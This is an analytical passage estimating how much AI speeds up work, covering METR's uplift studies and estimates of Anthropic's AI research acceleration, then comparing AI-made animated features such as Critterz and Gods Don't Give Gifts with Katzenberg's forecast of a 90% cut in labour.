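As of late November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, included no newer trial comparing developers with and without AI. METR has instead piloted a design that avoids some of the earlier problems. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud asked all participants to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further). They randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and allowed eight hours of active human work.

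People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Everyone did the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks best suited to AI or add new ones of little value. Nobody had to work without AI, which removed the main reason people had for refusing to take part. The researchers counted only active human time, so they did not have to decide how to treat the hours when an agent worked alone.

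The 1.8 figure measures the gain from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6, not the gain from using AI at all. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast. The pilot also covers a single task with an unusually clear measure of success. Much software work has no such measure, and passing automated tests is not always enough. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written pull requests that had passed a standard benchmark's tests.

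Even an accurate speedup figure for one task would not show how much faster a whole research programme moves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that broader question.

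## Anthropic: eight times the code and the pace of AI research

Anthropic has released figures on its code output, its researchers' productivity and its overall AI progress, which help show how much of a speedup survives from one stage to the next. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March, 130 members of its research teams estimated how much more they produced with the Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI, and the median answer was about four times. In April, the company wrote in that model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, that AI's effect on the overall pace of its AI progress was "well short of" a lasting doubling.

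These figures can all be accurate because they measure different things. The first counts the output of one step. The second is people's own estimate of their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, a wording that should exclude most Cadillac tasks. The third measures how quickly the company's models improve, which depends on both computing power and people.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" and puts the true gain in March somewhat below four times. It also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged by May 2026, but that share doesn't measure speed. An engineer who took as long to describe code to Claude as they used to take to type it would have a high share of AI-written code without working any faster.

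The poll is hard to interpret without its exact question. METR (2026) had similar trouble with a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

### From code to researcher output

Kwa works out what the eightfold rise would mean for a researcher's total output. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

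If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, researchers keep dividing their time equally between the two. They produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, so their overall output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

Kwa then lets σ vary. Anthropic reported the rise in total code, not the rise in code per hour of coding, and the two differ if people change how they spend their time. Call the rise in total code M, the speedup per hour of coding g, and the uplift in the researcher's output U. If researchers divide their time as well as possible, then:

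M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Combining this with the earlier formula for U gives the only values of g and U that fit an eightfold rise in code:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Uplift in researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel out. When σ is low, extra code is worth little, so researchers move hours from coding to other work. Producing eight times the code in fewer hours would require a very large coding speedup, which would free a lot of time. When σ is high, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to produce eight times the code.

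The eightfold rise also helps estimate σ. If σ were 0, researchers would want only as much code as the rest of their work could use. Even instant coding would let them at most double that other work, and therefore their code. If σ were 0.5, an eightfold rise would require coding to be 23 times faster and to take up 17% of researchers' time. Kwa considers that speedup too high and that share too low to be believable, which puts σ above 0.5. The GitHub study's value of 0.25 would require coding to be about 270 times faster and to take up 1.5% of researchers' time. Either Anthropic's researchers have better uses for extra code than the GitHub developers did, or much of their extra code isn't worth much.

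The near-cancellation holds only for increases close to eightfold. If code output had risen 30 times, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.5 for a σ of 0.5 and 8.5 for a σ of 2. So the method will become less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps rising.

The assumed share of time spent coding matters far more than σ. At σ = 1, an eightfold rise in code means an uplift of 1.9 if coding took 30% of researchers' time, and 4.3 if it took 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it.

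On GitHub, a similar rise in code came with only about 20% more releases. Kwa's result is much higher mainly because he assumes that coding was half of researchers' work and that they can spend the hours they save on other work. He also estimates the value of all their work, which may rise even if they finish the same number of projects.

### Longer code and less useful code

Kwa's figure is based on a single speedup for all code, but AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than code where mistakes matter more. His second model accounts for this difference. For example, a 27-fold speedup on low-stakes code would come with only a threefold speedup on high-stakes code. In this model, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

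The uplift could be smaller still if AI makes code longer. In METR's early-2025 trial, the central estimate was that developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If that also holds at Anthropic, the rise in code after adjusting for length is 4.4 times instead of eight, and the second model gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1.

Kwa doubts that longer code could account for more than a factor of about two. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and in his experience later models didn't write much longer code. But he points out that researchers who code very quickly may stop reading what they merge, which could let the code grow longer.

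Some of the extra code may do new things that hardly help research. The formulas already assume that additional code is worth less, so this lowers the estimate only if researchers write more low-value code than the formulas predict. They might do so because coding with AI is fun or convenient. They would then not be dividing their time as well as possible, and the total amount of code would no longer be a good guide to its value.

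Other considerations suggest a higher uplift. If AI also made the non-coding half of the work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Code output was still growing during the second quarter, and Kwa estimates that it had passed ten times its old level by the end of June.

Overall, Kwa puts the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5 times. He says this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. A reader of the forum version of his note describes one way this estimate could be too high: AI lets them test more product ideas at lower cost, but they find good ones about as often as before.

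### Computing power for experiments

Researchers usually have to train or run models on expensive chips to test an idea for a new AI model. If they work faster but don't get more chips, they may have to wait for experiments to run.

Ryan Greenblatt estimates the size of this effect in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety research organisation. He suggests that:

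speed of AI research = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. With computing power held fixed, Kwa's labour speedup of 2.83 makes research about 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55).

Greenblatt then lowers his estimate a second time. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the other third to training models with more computing power, which faster researchers don't affect. A research speedup of 1.77 therefore makes overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast.

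| | Starting from eight times the code | Starting from a true fourfold labour speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher output | 2.83 | 4 |
| Speed of AI research | 1.77 | 2.15 |
| Speed of AI progress | 1.5 | 1.75 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's April statement was compatible with researchers being nearly three times as productive. Doubling the pace of AI progress would take a labour speedup of about 5.3 times.

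The exponents are rough guesses. Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those a labour speedup of 2.83 would make research 1.4 or 2.1 times as fast. He prefers the Cobb-Douglas form, which puts no ceiling on how much labour alone can speed up research. If labour and computing power were strong complements, a shortage of chips would hold back research much more.

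Kwa points out that computing power isn't fixed in practice. It has been tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula makes research about 1.6 times faster each year even without help from AI. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" doesn't count this growth, so research could speed up a great deal without crossing it.

### What a true fourfold gain would imply

In April, Greenblatt did not believe that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. He begins his objection by defining a fourfold serial labour speedup as AI help worth as much to the company as having every employee do everything four times faster without AI, including thinking, writing and meetings. This is a far more demanding standard than doing last week's tasks four times faster. Such a speedup is also worth far more than having four times as many employees, who would have to coordinate and often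 wait for one another.

His own guess was a serial speedup of about 1.55, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he became convinced it was 4, he would cut his median estimate of the time until AI can do all of an AI company's coding from four years to about 1.3. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already much more capable than he had thought, rather than from the faster progress itself.

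Greenblatt also disputed a calculation in the system card. Anthropic wrote that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than it observed, or about 40 if the observed uplift was 4. Greenblatt's formula gives more than a fivefold increase in AI progress for a labour speedup of 40, although he doesn't trust it for changes much above 30. He thought Anthropic might be using its own model of AI progress that differs substantially from public models, and urged it to publish that model or let outsiders review it. If the company meant only a result of 40 on a survey that mostly captured impressions, he had no objection but wanted it to say so. He also asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and to say what its leaders believed and why.

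### The work left to people

Anthropic's own argument concerns which parts of the work still need people more than it concerns the current speedup. The company describes how new employees carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced ones choose how to reach a goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Claude has progressed in the same order, and people's role is increasingly to choose the problems and judge the results.

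Claude is strongest when someone has already set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic gives each new model the same small training program and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

In a more open-ended test, two researchers spent about a week on methods for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, and the computing cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

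The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion over what the researcher did 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. The test shows that the models are improving, but it doesn't show that they choose better than researchers do, because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had gone wrong.

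Anthropic puts setting direction at a single-digit percentage of the total work. If it took 5% of the original time and AI made everything else instant, then by Amdahl's law researchers could work up to 20 times faster. With computing power fixed, research would be about five times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. However, running 20 times as many experiments also produces 20 times as many results to judge. Unless AI takes over some of that judging, it will fill researchers' days long before they reach the 20-fold limit.

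Anthropic also expects code review to become a bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company already has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, so a lack of good judgement in AI about which research problems to choose would slow progress less than critics suppose.

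### Acceleration from April to November 2026

Mythos Preview was a bigger improvement than the previous trend predicted, but in April Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research. The July system card for Opus 5 stated that the model was "not close to substituting" for research staff and had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Fable 5.1 was released on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as well below the company's researchers and engineers in ability, and its effect on the speed of internal research as "in line with current trends".

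That trend was already steep. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version of its August risk report, while in a private version it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites later estimates of at least 1.5 times from the September system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from a subsequent card for a Haiku model. He adds that OpenAI's public statements are consistent with research speeding up.

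In September, Anthropic also began to report how much of its research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three measures that AI companies should publish. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning that it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. The share had been under 1% in February, and no part of the work was fully autonomous, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic had Claude rate about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records, so the index depends on Claude's view of its own role. It also doesn't measure how much sooner the work gets done.

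The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast as they had since March 2024 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

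That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic also improved relatively slowly before late 2025, which may exaggerate the change. Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast", for well-specified tasks only, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. They relied partly on evidence readers can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

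METR estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but now they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

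Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% overstates AI's contribution. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments, and METR ruled out training, but not experiments, as the cause of the acceleration. If researchers' productivity and computing power grew in proportion, Greenblatt's exponents would divide the 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for computing power. Tadepalli infers the growth in computing power from the company's incentives and doesn't measure it. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, the 36% is also partly due to AI.

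If AI progress really is 1.9 times as fast, Greenblatt's formulas imply that research itself must be about 2.35 times as fast. The labour speedup needed for that depends on the growth of computing power for experiments. If computing power had stayed on its earlier growth path, labour would need a speedup of 4.7. If it had grown in step with labour, a speedup of 2.35 would be enough, which is close to Kwa's estimate from code alone.

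Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a higher figure. She gives labour and computing power equal weight and estimates a labour speedup of four to nine times. She thinks it may now take a labour speedup of about ten times to keep up the pace, because researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff put their own speedup at about 12 times. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but the polls were emoji votes on Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

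Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause of the increase. Cotra believes the company has already crossed it. Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The November system card for Fable 5.2 did not settle the dispute. Mowshowitz (2026) accuses Anthropic of misleading readers on this point in his review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

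METR's finding also led forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, to revise their expectations (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. His formula gives a progress speedup of 1.18 for the labour speedup of 1.55 that he guessed in April, so his allowance for computing power may have been sound. He may instead have started from a labour speedup that was too low, or that AI tools had exceeded by the autumn.

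## Animated films and visual effects: the 90 per cent forecast and the films made since

Greenblatt expected too little of AI in 2026, while Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, may have expected too much. At a conference in Singapore in November 2023, he said a "world-class animated movie" used to take 500 artists five years. "I don't think it will take 10% of that three years from now," he added, according to Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%*.

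The forecast fell due in November 2026, but it can be read in more than one way. Five hundred artists working for five years is 2,500 artist-years, and a tenth of that is 250. Fifty artists could do that work in five years, or 250 artists in one. Cartoon Brew took Katzenberg to mean a cut in time as well as labour, which would shorten the schedule from five years to six months. If the crew and the schedule each fell to a tenth, the film would take 25 artist-years, or 1% of the old total. The mildest reading, 250 artist-years, is the fairest test of labour, and six months is a separate test of speed.

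The biggest animated films of 2026 were *Toy Story 5* and *The Super Mario Galaxy Movie*, which each took at least $1 billion worldwide, according to Cartoon Brew's *2027 Animated Movies*. They are weak evidence about the forecast, because their studios almost certainly began them years earlier. Katzenberg was forecasting what making a film would take by late 2026. A studio that started one that November and needed only six months would finish in May 2027.

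### The stages of an animated feature

Most big studio features are computer-animated, and their makers go through roughly these stages:

| Stage | What people do | Can a video generator replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Write the script, draw storyboards, rewrite | No |
| Design | Decide how characters and places look | Partly |
| Modelling | Build characters and sets as 3D objects, with controls for moving them | Largely |
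| Layout | Place the characters and the camera in each shot | Largely |
| Animation | Make the characters move and act | Largely |
| Lighting | Light each shot and add effects such as smoke | Largely |
| Rendering | Have computers calculate the final frames | Largely |
| Sound | Record voices, music and effects, and mix them | No |
| Edit | Choose and order the shots, from storyboards to final cut | No |

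A video generator uses AI to turn a written description or a reference picture into a moving shot. It handles everything from modelling to rendering in one operation, much like the chains of steps in the model by Demirer, Horton and colleagues. The film-maker can review just the finished clip, without first approving a 3D model, a camera position and a movement.

In this section, "image-making" means the five stages from modelling to rendering. Its share of the work differs between films, so the table shows the results of applying Amdahl's law to Katzenberg's 2,500 artist-years for four possible shares.

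| Image-making's share of the labour | Artist-years left if it becomes 10 times faster | Artist-years left if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,375 | 1,250 |
| 70% | 925 | 750 |
| 80% | 700 | 500 |
| 90% | 475 | 250 |

A tenfold speedup of image-making alone would cut the total to 250 artist-years only if image-making were the whole job. Even if AI eliminated image-making labour entirely, the total would fall that far only if image-making had been at least 90% of the old work. If its share was 80%, AI would also have to reduce the labour in other stages for the forecast to hold. For example, if image-making became 20 times faster, the other stages would still have to shrink from 500 artist-years to 150.

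A film's schedule is harder to cut than its labour, because a few people may spend years on the story before the studio hires most of its artists. Suppose a five-year film spends two years on story and design, two and a half on image-making, and half a year on sound and the final edit. Making the images ten times faster would shorten the schedule by 45%, to two and three-quarter years. If image-making took 80% of the labour, the same speedup would cut total labour by 72%.

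These stages also overlap. A director who changes the story late in production may have to throw away finished shots, so studios try to settle the story before they animate it. They have less need to do this when images are cheap to produce. A team can watch a rough version of the whole film early and rewrite the dull parts, which might shorten the story stage or lead to more rewriting.

### *Critterz* and the nine-month schedule

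*Critterz*, a family film about woodland creatures, was meant to show how much of this saving a real production could achieve. In September 2025 its producers announced a budget under $30 million and a nine-month schedule, compared with the usual $100 million to $200 million and three years, according to AFP's *OpenAI backs AI-animated film for Cannes debut* (2025). OpenAI supplied the tools and computing power. About 30 people were to work on the film, with artists drawing sketches for the AI tools and actors providing the voices, according to eWeek's *Hollywood's Latest AI Experiment* (2025). The producers hoped to show it at the Cannes Film Festival in May 2026.

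The nine months did not cover all the work on the film. In March 2025, Federation Studios' *Vertigo & Native Foreign Announce AI Animated Film* (2025) named the scriptwriters, who had yet to write the script, and said production would begin in April. There are 14 months between that announcement and the festival. The characters came from a short film that Chad Nelson, one of the producers, released in 2023.

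On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, its video generator (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026)). *Critterz* then missed the festival. Bloomberg's *AI Film 'Critterz' Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reports that the producers were looking for a new AI partner and a distributor, and planned to release the film in the first quarter of 2027, a delay of eight to ten months.

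Losing Sora may not explain all of it. The announcement came about seven weeks before the festival, when a film due to premiere there should have had nearly all its images. OpenAI also planned to shut Sora's app and website on 26 April but keep the API, through which other software can use the model, open until 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. A team with a few shots left could probably have finished them.

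The producers' presentation at Cannes suggests that much more was missing. Their sales company was only starting to sell distribution rights, and Screen Daily wrote that Nik Kleverov "will direct" the film. JoBlo's article on *Critterz* described the footage on offer as a first-look test. On 26 May, days after the festival, the trade database Production List still listed the film as in production.

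The supplier may be to blame, though. The producers may have heard about the closure before the public did and stopped using Sora at once, because shots from a different model might not match the ones they had. The Next Web's *Sora shutdown leaves Critterz at the Cannes market without its model* calls the closure part of the explanation for the missed premiere. If the team had to start the images again in late May, another nine months would take it to late February 2027, which fits the new date. But the date fits equally well if the team had made few images by then.

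Finding a distributor and booking cinemas also delay a film's release, however quickly the studio makes the images.

A forecaster should include delays from slow writing or selling in the estimate of a normal schedule, because they would recur on the next film. Losing a supplier is an occasional risk, best treated as a chance of a long delay. If *Critterz* does come out in early 2027, it will have taken 22 to 24 months from the first announcement. That would be about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as the usual three years, whereas the nine-month schedule implied four times as fast.

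### *Gods Don't Give Gifts*

Another film, Zack London's dystopian science fiction feature *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, did reach a cinema within weeks of Katzenberg's deadline, opening in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026. A generative model made every image in it. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) calls it the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature.

According to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), London told CBS that about 31 people worked on the film and that the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. The voices and music are human. According to Camp's *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (2026), the team included a co-writer, voice actors, composers, editors, animators and foley artists, who create everyday sounds such as footsteps.

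If all 31 people worked those hours for the full year, the film took about 97,000 hours, or 47 person-years at 40 hours a week. That is less than a fifth of the 250 artist-years in Katzenberg's forecast, and under 2% of his old total. The true figure is probably lower, since voice actors and composers rarely work on one film for a whole year. Katzenberg also counted only artists, while London's figure includes everyone.

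Some of the work came before that year, however. London had built an audience with AI-generated shorts set in the same fictional world as the film's stories. A studio starting from nothing would have had to invent that world, its characters and its visual style.

The film misses the forecast on elapsed time. A 90% cut would reduce five years to six months, and the film took a year. About seven weeks also separate its first cinema showing from its planned wide release on 22 January 2027. The producer, Edward Saatchi, described the first phase of the release as making cinema owners comfortable with the film, which an image generator can't speed up.

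Whether the film is "world-class" is the hardest part to judge. In the first days, Camp found no reviews by critics, only a handful of mixed comments from people who said they had seen it. One praised the characters, while others found the story weak. Camp notes that nobody can tell whether these people really had seen the film, so their comments are poor evidence. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences ruled the film ineligible for the animated feature Oscar only because its rules define animation as a human craft.

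The film's structure may have made it easier to produce. It tells four separate stories, Takahashi (2026) explains in *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters*, so many characters and places don't have to keep the same look throughout. Saatchi told Takahashi that he had suggested a feature because the field had matured. Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, calls the release a possible test of how audiences receive such films.

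Some of the difference between 31 people and Katzenberg's 500 also has causes other than AI. A small crew can make an outstanding animated film without a video generator if it chooses a suitable story and style. A small team in Latvia used free software to make *Flow*, which won the animated feature Oscar in 2025. Cartoon Brew notes that the film's whole budget was smaller than a star voice actor's fee for a big Hollywood film.

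London's film should be compared with what the same team would have made without AI. London calls the technology "a new form of CGI" for things that would otherwise be prohibitively expensive. If so, the team would have made a different film without AI, or none, rather than hire hundreds of artists to make this one by hand. In METR's terms, the comparison with 500 artists is closer to uplift on new tasks than to uplift in value, and it can overstate the gain for the same reason.

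### Cheaper films, narrower counts

Several other AI features reportedly cost far less. According to Fletcher, Hooroo Jackson wrote, directed and produced *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict*, an animated film of nearly 90 minutes, in six months for $405. *Dreams of Violets*, which imitates live action, cost $2,000 and took one man two months of evenings, after which his brother did post-production work. Its makers give these figures in a press release, Morningstar's *Dreams of Violets to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*.

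*Hell Grind* is a 95-minute action fantasy from Higgsfield, a company that sells an AI video platform. Higgsfield says 15 people made it for under $500,000, and its chief executive told Screen Daily that a comparable traditional film could cost around $50 million. Woman.ph's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, which appears to be the company's own announcement, calls the widely repeated production time of 14 days a "generation window", meaning the period in which the team generated clips. That period might not include the writing, sound or final edit.

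| Film | People | Reported time | What the time covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzenberg's traditional film | 500 artists | 5 years | Whole film | not given |
| *Critterz*, as planned | about 30 | 9 months | Production | under $30 million |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | about 31 | 1 year | The team's work on the film | not given |
| *Hell Grind* | 15 | 14 days | Generating clips | under $500,000 |
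| *Dreams of Violets* | 2 | 2 months of evenings | One brother's work, before post-production | $2,000 |
| *DreadClub* | 1 | 6 months | Whole film | $405 |

The costs, like the times, are hard to compare. *Dreams of Violets* relied on software the brothers had already developed, and its $2,000 cost can hardly include a normal wage for either of them. Computing took $400,000 of *Hell Grind*'s $500,000 budget. The remaining $100,000 would pay 15 people about $6,700 each, which is plausible for two weeks' work but low for several months. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* suggests that the total may reflect what the clips cost, or would cost, on Higgsfield's platform. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* reports that the film played at a side event near the Cannes festival, not at the festival itself as some reports had said, and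 treats the company's other claims with caution.

Even after generous corrections, all these films used far less than 10% of Katzenberg's figure of 2,500 artist-years. One person working for six months is 0.02% of it. So if any animated feature counts, the forecast was far too cautious. It is demanding only because it specifies "world-class" films, and nobody has yet shown that a film of that standard can be made using AI with a tenth of the old effort.

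### One effects shot and one advertisement

Reports of fast AI film-making often concern a single shot. In July 2025, Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos told investors that the company's Argentine series *El Eternauta* had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. He said the team finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with traditional effects tools.

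Nobody made the same sequence in the traditional way, so the figure compares a real production time with an estimate. It also covers a very small part of the series. If the collapse would have taken 1% of all the work, doing it ten times faster would save 0.9%.

Even the 0.9% saving may not have occurred. Sarandos also said that the series could not have afforded the sequence by the usual methods. Without AI, the makers would presumably have cut the collapse or shown less of it, in which case the gain was a better-looking series. James Cameron has made a similar forecast for film effects. According to eWeek, he thinks AI could double the speed of completing a shot and leave film-makers more time for creative work.

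Coca-Cola made its 2025 Christmas advertisement, a finished but very short work, in about a month, the Wall Street Journal reported. The company used to start such projects a year ahead. About 100 people took part, roughly as many as in the company's productions without AI. Five of them, specialists at the AI studio Silverside, prompted and refined more than 70,000 video clips.

The Coca-Cola advertisement took much less time to make, but about as many people worked on it. Total labour may still have fallen, because 100 people can put in fewer hours over a month than over a year. The advertisement was also unusually well suited to a speedup. It remade a famous one from 1995, so Coca-Cola already had the idea, the trucks and the song. It had no long story to rewrite, and the company could place it on television without first finding a distributor.

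### Discarded takes

The 70,000 clips suggest that getting a usable clip takes longer than generating a single one. A generator produces a clip within minutes, but many clips have a wrong movement, a distorted hand or a face that changes, so the film-maker keeps generating clips until one is good enough.

*Hell Grind* has the clearest count of clips generated per shot kept. Its first 25 minutes contain 253 shots, averaging about six seconds each. The team generated 16,181 clips to get them, or about 64 per shot.

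Suppose an artist needs 40 hours to make a shot by hand, and an AI-generated clip takes three minutes of a person's time to request, watch and judge. Making one clip is 800 times faster than making the shot by hand. But if the artist chooses from 64 clips, the work takes 3.2 hours and the speedup falls to 12.5 times. If someone then spends an hour repairing the chosen clip, it falls to about 9.5 times.

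Discarded takes alone don't cancel out that very large gain, but they shift costs from labour to computing. If the rest of *Hell Grind* needed clips at the same rate, its 95 minutes took about 61,500 clips, at roughly $6.50 of computing each. The company would have paid for the discarded clips too, bringing the cost of each finished shot to more than $400.

At that rate, increasing the share of usable clips saves more than generating clips faster. Keeping one clip in 16 would cut the computing bill from $400,000 to $100,000 and the judging time by three quarters. A generator that was twice as fast but no more reliable would do little to reduce either. When a new model generates clips faster, forecasters should therefore check what share of them film-makers keep.

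The number of takes also depends on how demanding the client is. Coca-Cola's specialists went through more than 70,000 clips for an advertisement of about a minute, while *Hell Grind* used about 650 per finished minute. The two counts may not be comparable, because Coca-Cola's may include small refinements and clips for alternative versions. But a company guarding a famous brand has good reason to reject clips that an experimental filmmaker would accept, so the number of clips per finished minute in one kind of film is a poor guide to the number in another.

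### Consistency between shots

A clip can look good and still be unusable because it doesn't match the shots around it. The hero's jacket must have the same buttons, the room must have the same windows, and the light must come from the same side. If one clip in eight is good by itself and one in eight of those matches the surrounding shots, the team keeps one clip in 64. This is only one way to get *Hell Grind*'s ratio, but it shows how the effects of two moderate problems can multiply.

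Traditional computer animation gets much of this consistency from the modelling stage. Artists build a character once and use the same model in every shot. If the director wants a different jacket, they change the model and render the shots again. A generated clip has no such model. Film-makers can give the generator reference pictures to keep a character recognisable, but a late change to the jacket may mean generating every affected shot again and discarding more takes. The generator also merges the middle stages of the pipeline, which removes the points where an artist could have corrected one thing without changing the rest.

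The problem grows with length. If each finished shot has a 99% chance of matching the rest, a ten-shot advertisement has about a 90% chance of containing no mismatches. A feature with 960 shots, about as many as *Hell Grind* would have at its early pace, would contain nearly ten on average. Someone has to watch the whole film to find them, then replace each one without creating another.

An effects shot such as the collapse in *El Eternauta* mostly avoids the consistency problem, because the camera has already recorded the actors and streets around it and the generated images have to match only a few seconds of existing footage. The tenfold figure comes from this easier case, so it may not carry over to a film made entirely of generated shots.

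AI animation has other difficulties besides consistency, and they appear even in films much shorter than a feature. The animators Guillermo Miranda and Javier de la Chica used AI to make an 11-minute short based on *Don Quixote*, about an eighth of the length of a typical feature. In *Two animators reveal the roles, risks and limits of making Don Quixote*, Dean (2026) interviewed them about what AI still can't do and reports that the work exposed "serious creative limits". Their account carries some weight because they finished the film and have also animated without AI.

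These limits may not last. Generators have improved quickly, and films released in late 2026 mostly reflect the tools their makers had some months earlier. Better control over characters would reduce both mismatches and discarded takes. In the worked example, cutting clips per shot from 64 to eight would raise the speedup from 12.5 to 100, even if each clip took just as long to make.

### More revisions when each one is cheap

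A director may ask for more versions of a shot when better tools make each one faster to produce. If a new version takes an artist a day, the director accepts one that is nearly right, but if it takes under an hour, the director may try another camera angle, then a different time of day, then a funnier reaction.

Suppose a shot used to go through five versions, each taking an artist eight hours to make and the director half an hour to review. AI makes the artist's work ten times faster, but each review still takes half an hour.

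| | Versions | Making | Reviewing | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 | 40 hours | 2.5 hours | 42.5 hours | 1.0 |
| With AI, same number of versions | 5 | 4 hours | 2.5 hours | 6.5 hours | 6.5 |
| With AI, four times as many versions | 20 | 16 hours | 10 hours | 26 hours | 1.6 |

Production keeps most of the tenfold speedup if the director still asks for five versions of each shot, but if the director asks for 20, most of it is used to make the extra versions. The director also becomes the bottleneck, because reviewing a film of 1,000 shots takes 2,500 hours with five versions of each and 10,000 hours with 20. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is an increase from 15 months to five years. The director would have to delegate the choices, spend less time on each version or ask for fewer.

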